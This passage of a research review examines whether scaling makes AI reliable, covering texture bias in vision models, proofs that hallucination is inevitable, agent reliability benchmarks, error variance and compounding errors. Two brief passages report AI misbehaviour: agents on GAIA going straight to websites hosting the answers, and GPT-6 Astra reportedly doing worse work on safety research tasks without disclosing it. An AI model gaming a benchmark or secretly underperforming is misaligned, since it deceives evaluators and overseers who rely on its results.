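Larger models have come much closer to human vision in another respect. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People called it a cat, but standard networks tended to call it an elephant. The team measured this tendency by counting the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

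$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, had one of 22.1 percent.

Texture is often enough to classify ImageNet's photographs. A network limited to patches 9 pixels wide, too small to show most objects' outlines, still had the right label among its top five for 70 percent of pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the object. The patch network scored only 10 percent on repainted pictures. But a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures learned to use shape, and its shape bias rose to 81 percent. It was also more accurate under almost every distortion the team tried, except blurring.

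Five years later, ViT-22B reached a shape bias of 87 percent without training on repainted images. It had 22 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 billion images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that this was the highest shape bias recorded in a vision model, and that most others scored between 20 and 30 percent. ResNet-50's preference for texture is therefore not shared by all networks trained on ordinary photographs.

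However, size may be only part of the reason ViT-22B relies more on shape. It is a vision transformer, and *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) had already found that vision transformers rely more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do. Reducing texture bias also doesn't require an enormous dataset. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training programme, modelled on how human sight develops, that used at most 1.5 million images. Scale is one of several ways to reduce texture bias, and changing the training images takes far fewer resources.

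The test itself has also been criticised. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the "texture" in the combined pictures also carried colour and pieces of the object's outline, and that the icons people clicked to answer may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) likewise found shape information in the texture cues. The formula for shape bias also ignores answers that match neither cue. A network that named the shape in 10 pictures out of 100 and the texture in 2 would have a shape bias of 83 percent, even though its other 88 answers matched neither. The test may therefore have exaggerated the original contrast between people and networks, though the rise in shape bias from ResNet-50 to ViT-22B is too large to dismiss easily.

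### Models that read images and text

A model that answers questions about pictures usually has a vision component, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write the answer. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) measured an average shape bias in such models of 61.6 percent when they answered questions and 63.9 percent when they wrote captions. The CLIP network that many of them used as their vision component scored roughly 60 percent. Most of the models scored slightly higher than that, and all scored far below people.

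Perception involves more than recognising objects. *Vision language models are blind* (2024), by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models on seven very simple tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross and naming the circled letter in a word. The models averaged about 58 percent accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 78 percent. They did much better when the shapes were far apart.

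The paper also examined the vision components separately. A simple classifier could work out the right answers from their output, so the language models had failed to use information that was available to them. A possible reason, according to Mohsin and colleagues, is that language dominates the joint training of such models and their visual features adapt too little. That would also fit Gu and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 could answer many medical questions without the image. If so, a larger vision component alone would not solve the problem.

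Leading models can now read much harder pictures, but misjudged positions and miscounted objects still caused most of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. Extra reasoning also helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less with pictures than with mathematical and symbolic tasks. This may be because a model that misreads a picture then reasons carefully from the wrong facts. Unlike spelling out a word, which gives a model the letters it needs, writing more about a picture doesn't add details the model missed. Tools that let the model enlarge part of the picture and look again might help more.

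### Driverless cars

A perception error in a car can kill someone, so some developers don't rely on better image recognition alone. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, combines cameras with detailed maps, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. A system with only cameras has to infer an object's distance from images, while lidar measures it directly, even if the software can't identify the object. Tesla relies more heavily on scale, using cameras and networks trained on large amounts of driving data from its customers' cars.

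Waymo's approach has a good safety record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Those miles are too few to compare deaths, since the United States averages only a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven.

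Crash rates measure the whole system, including its planning software and the choice of where to drive, so they can't show how much the sensors, maps or training data each contributed. Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't separate their effects either, because the companies differ in too many other ways.

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car drove into a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, despite its cameras, radar and lidar. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the roadway. Waymo recalled 672 cars, changed how the software scored such objects and added the missing edges to its maps.

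## Proofs that some errors can never be removed

Developers could in principle fix shortcuts, gaps in the data, tokenization and weak vision. But some critics claim that certain errors would remain after any change to a model's size, data or design. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that every language model will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver. Mohsin and colleagues add arguments based on unsolvable problems and limited memory, and conclude that developers can reduce hallucination in particular areas but never eliminate it.

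### The diagonal argument

The first proof adapts Georg Cantor's argument that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues treat a model as a program that turns one string of text into another. They define a truth as a rule that gives one correct output for every input, and a hallucination as any departure from that rule. A program is a finite piece of text, so they can put a whole class of models in a numbered list, including every stage of every model's training. One such class, which includes existing language models, contains all models whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. They also number the possible inputs, then define the correct answer to input $i$ as something other than what model $i$ outputs.

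| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Model 1 is wrong about input 1, model 2 about input 2, and so on for every model on the list. Enlarging a model or training it for longer doesn't help, because the new version is already on the list and so is wrong about its own input.

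Xu and colleagues strengthen the result from one error per model to infinitely many. They define the correct answer to input $i$ as one that none of the first $i$ models gives. Model 5 is then wrong about input 5 and every later input. This requires an unlimited supply of possible answers, because if the only options were "yes" and "no", two models could give both and leave no answer to define as correct.

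Mohsin and colleagues offer a version that works with two answers, but their proof contains a slip. For input $k$, they reverse the answer of model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, the remainder from dividing $k$ by $k+1$. That remainder is always $k$, so they reverse each model's answer only once. They could repair the proof by returning to every model repeatedly, for example in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on. Each model would then be wrong infinitely often, though not necessarily at a high rate. Over the first 500,500 inputs, this order reverses model 0's answer only 1,000 times, or 0.2 percent of the time, and the share keeps falling.

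The theorem is correct, but it's hard to see what it has to do with the questions people ask. Xu and colleagues construct their "truth" from the models' outputs so that it contradicts them, and nothing connects it to medicine, law or geography. They prove only that for any such list of models, some possible truth contradicts every model on it. They argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but the proof gives no reason to think that this possible truth is the actual truth, which is what users care about.

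They also prove a much more encouraging theorem. If a program can list a family of computable truths, then some model could learn whichever member is the real one from finitely many examples, with no errors remaining. One method is to adopt the first rule on the list that fits all the examples so far. This could be extremely slow, but the theorem means that the diagonal argument rules out only a model that could learn every computable truth.

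Their experiments don't test the theorem either. They asked several models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each added letter, so a model with a limited running time must fail once the strings are long enough. But GPT-4 failed at seven letters, where the complete list has only 128 strings. That list fits easily within its output limit, so the failure looks like ordinary unreliability.

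### The halting problem

Programmers ask whether a program will finish or run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. For any model that always answers "halts" or "runs forever", someone can write a program, D, that queries the model on whether D will halt and then does the opposite. D loops forever if the model answers "halts" and stops if it answers "runs forever", so the model is wrong about D either way.

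Mohsin and colleagues show that such a model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could store the right answers to those in a table. The model and the table together would then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Both arguments assume that the model must choose one of the two answers. A model that can also abstain could run the program for a million steps, answer "halts" if it stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". This model would never be wrong, though often unhelpful.

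Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that a system that always responds and never makes an error must abstain on some questions that have provable answers. Given a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, no program that always either answers or abstains can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the statements the axioms don't settle. It could search through every possible proof, but the search would never end for an unsettled statement, and no general rule determines when to give up. This limit doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where an algorithm can settle every statement.

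Some of the critics' examples work only if abstention counts as failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) suggests asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate, and counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task. But a model that explains why it can't comply hasn't said anything false.

We also can't infer from Turing's theorem how often a model will be wrong about the programs people write. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,328 tasks from a software verification competition and let them answer "unknown". GPT-5, asked once per program, had an F1 score of 0.98 for programs that always halt and 0.97 for those that might not. Missed cases and false alarms both lower this score.

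The competition gives 2 points for correctly answering that a program halts and deducts 32 if that answer is wrong, so a model should answer "halts" only if it is more than 94 percent sure. Sultan and colleagues therefore also drew ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" whenever the answers disagreed. With this rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than every specialised tool except the winner, PROTON. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, improved from 225 points to 2,895. The tasks are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. GPT-5 gave a valid formal proof for only 41 percent of the programs it correctly identified as non-halting.

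The programs a checker fails on can be infinite in number and still be a vanishing share of all programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied a simple machine that moves along a tape with a left end. As the number of internal states grows, almost all programs send the machine off the end of the tape before it repeats a state. A checker can decide whether each of these programs halts by running it for as many steps as it has states. But the proof doesn't work for a tape that is endless in both directions, and nobody needs to check programs that run off the tape. We can therefore learn little about the programs that matter from an error rate averaged over all possible programs.

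These theorems apply to every computable system, whether it is a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a mixture. They apply to people too, if a computer could in principle simulate what a person does. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) correctly describes the difficulty as "not one of scale but principle", but the same principle limits the expert systems that the paper proposes to build with language models. The halting problem is therefore no reason to prefer a redesign to a larger model.

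### Limited memory and data

A more concrete argument is that a finite model can't store unlimited facts. There are roughly $2^c$ possible models that take $c$ bits to describe, while $m$ independent yes-or-no facts have $2^m$ possible combinations of answers. If $m$ is much larger than $c$, models of that size can match hardly any of the combinations. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that errors on arbitrary facts are inevitable, but this follows only if there are more such facts than the model has room for.

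The argument also doesn't explain why a model that runs out of room invents facts when it could simply forget some. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation that requires only finitely many facts. Their model has to distinguish a set of facts with no pattern, such as phone numbers, from all other plausible statements. It may treat anything it hasn't seen as false, so it never has to guess at unseen truths, as a calibrated base model does. Suppose it accepts every fact but also accepts a share $\varepsilon$ of the false statements. If facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements, the memory it needs for each fact is at least about

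$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ bits}$$

Each extra bit per fact halves $\varepsilon$, but no fixed number of bits brings it to zero. Suppose there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts nearly 1,000 falsehoods for each fact. With 30 bits, it accepts fewer than one for every thousand facts.

Guo and Li also prove that a model with limited memory, if judged by logarithmic loss, does best by being confident about all the facts and equally confident about some falsehoods. Forgetting facts or being unsure about everything would give a higher loss. They find the same tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in language models fine-tuned on the identification numbers of real books.

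More memory therefore reduces these errors quickly, which favours scaling, and the earlier estimate of storage capacity suggests that large models have plenty. But Guo and Li argue that the memory available for arbitrary facts may be much smaller than a model's size suggests, because the model also needs that memory for language and reasoning, which do more to lower the loss. A model that can look facts up in a database avoids this problem because it doesn't have to store them in its parameters.

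Mohsin and colleagues also try to calculate how much data a model needs to learn arbitrary facts. For $m$ independent yes-or-no facts with random answers, they state that keeping the error rate below $\varepsilon$ on all of them, with confidence $1-\delta$, requires at least on the order of

$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}$$

examples. But their proof starts from a standard result about how many examples are sufficient and treats that number as necessary.

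A learner that simply memorises can do far better. Suppose that every example is correct and that each fact is equally likely to come up. After $n$ examples, the chance that a particular fact hasn't appeared is at most $e^{-n/m}$, so the chance that any of the $m$ facts is missing is at most $me^{-n/m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$n = m\ln\frac{m}{\delta}$$

For a million facts and a $\delta$ of 1 percent, about 18 million examples are enough for the memoriser to get every fact right. With $\varepsilon$ also at 1 percent, Mohsin and colleagues' formula gives about 184 billion, ignoring a constant factor. The bound fails whatever the constant is, because it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, while the memoriser's 18 million doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

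The formula would have the right form if the examples were unreliable. Suppose each mention of a fact is correct with probability $\frac{1}{2}+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is small. A learner then needs on the order of $\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}$ mentions of each fact to tell which answer is right, which gives the paper's formula with $\gamma$ in place of $\varepsilon$. But even at 3 percent, the top of the paper's range for errors in training data, $\gamma$ is 0.47 and $1/\gamma^2$ is only about 4.5. The data required still grows at least in proportion to the number of facts, and the long tail makes it grow faster, but the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ has no support.

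### Inevitable but rare errors

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model is wrong for infinitely many inputs. But they point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but fewer than one user in a million will encounter one.

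They measure a model $h$ by its hallucination probability,

$$\Pr(h(S) \notin F(S))$$

where $S$ is a question drawn at random from those users ask, and $F(S)$ is the set of acceptable answers to it. They prove that a training method exists that can almost certainly bring this probability below any chosen level above zero, whatever the truth is, if it has enough good data.

The method is rote memorisation, which stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. With enough examples, questions missing from the training set become so rare that they hardly affect the result.

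The proof has demanding conditions. The training questions have to be independent draws from the same distribution as users' questions, and their answers have to be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues note that it's essentially enough if the most common answer to each question is acceptable. The truth also can't change over time. To know in advance how much data is enough, a developer needs some information about how long users' questions are.

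Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how language works, every training method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, for example, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 characters. Real models need far less data because language has structure they can learn. The theorem doesn't account for that structure, so we can't use it to predict how reliable they will become.

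The reply still shows that infinitely many errors need not be frequent. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault. That does not rule out the critics' other explanations, including the statistical bound for calibrated models, which does concern how often errors occur. A low average error rate also offers little protection when users' questions differ from the training data, or when someone searches for inputs that make the model fail, as attackers do with adversarial examples.

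## Whether reliability rises with capability

Proofs that some errors are inevitable don't establish how common those errors will be, so the dispute depends on measurements. People who expect scaling to make AI reliable usually assume that reliability rises with capability, because a model that gets more answers right gets fewer wrong. Critics reply that developers have raised capability much faster than reliability, and that greater capability doesn't guarantee greater reliability.

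Recent evidence supports the claim that reliability rises but lags behind capability. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues made a stronger claim in the title of their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested models that predate today's reasoning models, and the title doesn't hold as a general rule for newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is more accurate than its predecessor and also has a lower hallucination rate.

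### Fifteen models over 24 months

Much of that evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They turned their four properties of reliability into twelve metrics and used them to evaluate 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could use software tools as well as write text.

The agents attempted two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and combining the information. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

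Each agent attempted every task five times. The team switched off the random choice of tokens where a model allowed it, so that any variation came from other sources, such as rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic. The team also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing, and changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

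Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7 percent of attempts across the two benchmarks and the most accurate on 80 percent. Their reliability scores were much closer, at 0.69 and 0.85.

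The average hides differences between the metrics. The table compares older and newer models from two companies, using figures from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Perfect calibration scores 1. For the last column, the team paired every success with every failure and calculated the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence ratings would score about 0.5.

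| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Telling successes from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
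| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Calibration improved in all three comparisons, as it did in recent models generally. Newer models also tended to break fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed all the rules in 88 percent of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 94 percent. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2, at 93.6 percent compared with 94.9 percent. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation for every model.

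Agents made less progress at telling their own successes from their failures. GPT-5.5 was clearly better at this than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was worse than its predecessor on both benchmarks. A well-calibrated agent can still be bad at this. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and reports 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help a user find the 20 percent that failed.

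Consistency improved little across the 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their attempts vary more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well when a tool failed, but several did notably worse when the team reworded the instructions. The most sensitive agent lost about a third of its accuracy on GAIA.

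### How accuracy affects the consistency score

The table seems more encouraging about consistency than the study's conclusion, since the newer model scored higher in every comparison. Part of the explanation lies in how the team calculates the score. For each task, it takes the share of runs that succeeded, $p$, and computes

$$\text{outcome consistency} = (2p-1)^2$$

then averages the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A success rate of 50 percent scores 0, one of 90 percent scores 0.64, and one of 99 percent scores 0.96.

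An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave a task zero unless every attempt had the same result, so four successes in five attempts scored no better than a coin toss. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. With the corrected formula, four successes in five score 0.36.

Failing every time counts for as much as succeeding every time, so the score depends on accuracy. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows how much this matters:

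| Accuracy on GAIA | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9 to 26.3% | 3 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| 30.8 to 62.8% | 8 | 0.58 to 0.76 |
| 68.5 to 79.2% | 4 | 0.83 to 0.84 |

The least accurate agent ties for the highest consistency because it nearly always fails. Agents in the middle succeed at many tasks only some of the time, which lowers their consistency scores. The best agents complete many of those tasks every time. This pattern is roughly what someone who expects capability to bring consistency would predict, but a straight trend line through all 15 agents would miss it.

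But the pattern has exceptions. The four leading agents have almost identical consistency scores, although their accuracy differs by more than ten points. GPT-5.5 is an even clearer exception. Princeton's *Agent* page lists its overall consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, where its accuracy was 62.8 percent. Another agent was considerably more consistent on GAIA, with an accuracy of 54.7 percent.

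Accuracy also affects the predictability score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose an agent knows its overall success rate but nothing about individual tasks, so it always reports that rate as its confidence. It scores 0.75 if it succeeds 50 percent of the time and 0.84 if it succeeds 80 percent of the time. These two metrics therefore depend on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. Some of the small rise in overall reliability may just reflect better accuracy.

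### The objection that accuracy is enough

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability needs no separate attention because a sufficiently capable model will have it anyway. A model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by reporting complete confidence every time. They accept this for a perfect model but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in reliability. If an agent fails on the same tasks each time, its owner can find those tasks and give them to someone else, which isn't possible if it fails on different tasks each time.

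They add that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so models will stay far from perfect accuracy for the foreseeable future. This part of the reply is less convincing. An airline that uses an agent to process refunds has no reason to care how the agent does on a harder test, as long as it keeps getting better at refunds. Most users care about how reliability on a fixed job changes as models improve.

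The study provides only weak evidence on that question. It covers two benchmarks and uses only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. GPT-4o judged whether agents had broken the rules, and it can make mistakes. The agents ran with random token sampling switched off, which may have made some look more reliable than they would be in normal use. On τ-bench, an agent with 80 percent accuracy fails the equivalent of only about five tasks, too few to show much about whether it can recognise its failures. The accuracies on the dashboard also fit three attempts at each τ-bench task better than the five that the paper describes.

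The team also had to repair GAIA. They found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website hosting the answers, and they blocked the common sites before producing the final results.

More fundamentally, the comparison can't isolate the effect of scaling, because the 15 models differ in training as well as size. Rabanser and colleagues take their results as a sign that scaling alone is not enough, but they also call for studies that control for size, data and scaffold.

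The results also don't include the best current models. In late November 2026, the newest models on Princeton's dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team reported that these models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones but that their reliability had not improved comparably. On GAIA, it found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

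For later models, Kelly and colleagues' test of short, simple questions is the closest substitute. It partly supports the optimists on consistency, since GPT-6.2 Astra rarely answered the same prompt correctly on one try and incorrectly on another. But a more capable model can also fail in a new way. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no such gap.

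### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a narrower question that bears on the same dispute. When a model is wrong, how much of its error repeats, and how much changes from one attempt to the next? They borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

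If a model passes a pass-or-fail task with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$, which splits into a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 80 percent. The first always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has an 80 percent chance of passing each task. Its error of 0.2 consists of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 80 percent.

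Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question, because a handful would give a poor estimate of the average. To study the effect of model size, they used Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models questions from a general knowledge test and grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them.

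Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, because bias shrank faster than variance there. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend for hard questions as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the same test, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Error-incoherence also rose with the length of a model's reasoning, and reasoning length predicted it better than model size did.

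The paper also includes a cleaner test of scaling in the narrow sense, using small networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, all trained on the same data. The networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but a larger share of their remaining error was variance. In this setting, extra size reduced systematic error proportionally more than it reduced inconsistency. The task is very different from anything people use AI for, and the paper doesn't test why the pattern occurs.

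Hägele and colleagues conclude from these results that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence. That may be right, but when variance makes up a larger share of a model's error, the model hasn't necessarily become more erratic, since its total error has shrunk.

The Princeton figures illustrate the difference. Because $(2p-1)^2$ equals $1-4p(1-p)$, an agent's variance is a quarter of 1 minus its consistency score. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 0.475, of which about 0.068 was variance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error was 0.238 and the variance about 0.043. Both variances are somewhat too low because the number of runs was small. Variance fell by more than a third, but the repeated part of the error fell by about half, so error-incoherence rose from 14 to 18 percent.

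The newer model is therefore more consistent, even though inconsistency makes up a larger share of its remaining error. Some of the disagreement about reliability comes from choosing one of these measures and ignoring the other. The absolute amount of inconsistency matters more to a user who wants to know how often the agent will fail, while the share matters to someone trying to fix the remaining failures.

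### Voting and shared errors

Whether errors come from variance or bias affects how they can be fixed, because averaging answers can remove variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a difficult science test, then averaged them in groups. Variance fell in proportion to group size, so averaging ten answers cut it to about a tenth, but bias stayed the same.

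Voting works in a similar way. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model answers it five times independently, each time with probability $p$ of being right. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If $p$ is 80 percent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If $p$ is 40 percent, voting lowers accuracy to 32 percent, because the model is wrong more often than right and voting amplifies that tendency. On a test split evenly between these two kinds of question, voting would raise accuracy only from 60 to 63 percent. Voting can do better when there are many possible answers, since a correct answer with 40 percent of the votes may still beat several wrong ones that split the rest.

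Voting across repeated answers would barely help GPT-6.2 Astra on Kelly and colleagues' questions, because the model repeats nearly all its errors. It could help a less consistent model more, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro on the scientific images in VIALS-AA.

Collecting votes from different models can get around a single model's bias, but only if the models make different mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that language models often share training data and fail in similar ways. Suppose five models are each right 80 percent of the time, but on half of the questions they all give the same answer, right or wrong. Their majority is right 87 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent if they were independent. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, voting will become less useful as models improve.

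Averaging also requires making several attempts before any of them takes effect. A chatbot can draft five answers before it shows one to the user, but an agent usually can't undo deleting a file or paying out a refund. It has to compare several attempts before it acts, so someone must know in advance which actions are worth the extra computation.

### A decisive test

Better evidence would come from models trained with the same recipe at several sizes and given the same tools. Researchers would test them on a fixed set of ordinary jobs, with many runs and rewordings of each. Accuracy will almost certainly rise with size, so researchers would learn more by comparing models at the same accuracy, such as a small model on easy jobs and a large one on harder jobs, both succeeding 80 percent of the time.

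If the large model's failures were more repeatable and its confidence better distinguished them from its successes, capability would be improving reliability beyond what accuracy alone provides. If the two models were the same on both measures, the gains would come only from making fewer mistakes. The critics would have the strongest case if the large model were more erratic at the same accuracy, and if erratic failures on the fixed jobs stopped falling as models grew further.

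Such a test needs far more than five runs per job. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of passing all five and looking perfect. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails at a particular job less than 1 percent of the time, a tester needs to see 299 successes in a row.

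## Whether small errors compound over long tasks

An agent that gets 99 percent of single steps right will finish only about 37 percent of tasks that need a hundred steps, if any mistake ruins the task. In a 2023 debate, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this kind of arithmetic to argue that language models were doomed. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

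$$(1-e)^n$$

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. If $e$ is one in a thousand, the model gets 37 percent of its 1,000-token answers right but fewer than 1 percent of its 5,000-token answers. LeCun thought that only a major redesign could fix this.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that such arguments assume that the chance of error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects itself. Both assumptions are doubtful for text. Most tokens carry little risk because a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways, but a few carry a lot. A reasoning model may also correct a wrong sum a few lines later.

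### The horizon formula

If the two assumptions do hold, we can calculate how long a task a model can manage. A model with step accuracy $p$ completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to the success rate $s$ that a user requires and taking logarithms gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
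| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues think the formula is a reason to keep scaling, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. A model that improves from 99 to 99.5 percent on a short test can do tasks about twice as long, though the gain looks small. But the last column shows that tasks must be much shorter for anyone who needs dependable results. A model with 99.9 percent step accuracy completes half of all 693-step tasks, while a user who requires 99 percent success can give it tasks of only 10 steps.

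If a system corrects a share $r$ of its errors before they do harm, the harmful error rate falls to $e(1-r)$, and the horizon grows by a factor of about $1/(1-r)$. Correcting nine errors in ten therefore lengthens the horizon as much as making errors ten times rarer. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to produce in November 2026 would have had no chance if every error had been fatal, but proof-checking software rejects wrong steps and the system can try again.

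### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions on a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. Each model received a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The team tested models from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

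All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5 percent per turn, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn.

Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains didn't seem to diminish over the few sizes available. The gains can't have come from filling in missing knowledge, since mid-sized models could already do a single turn. Combining several answers from the same model did not bring a comparable improvement.

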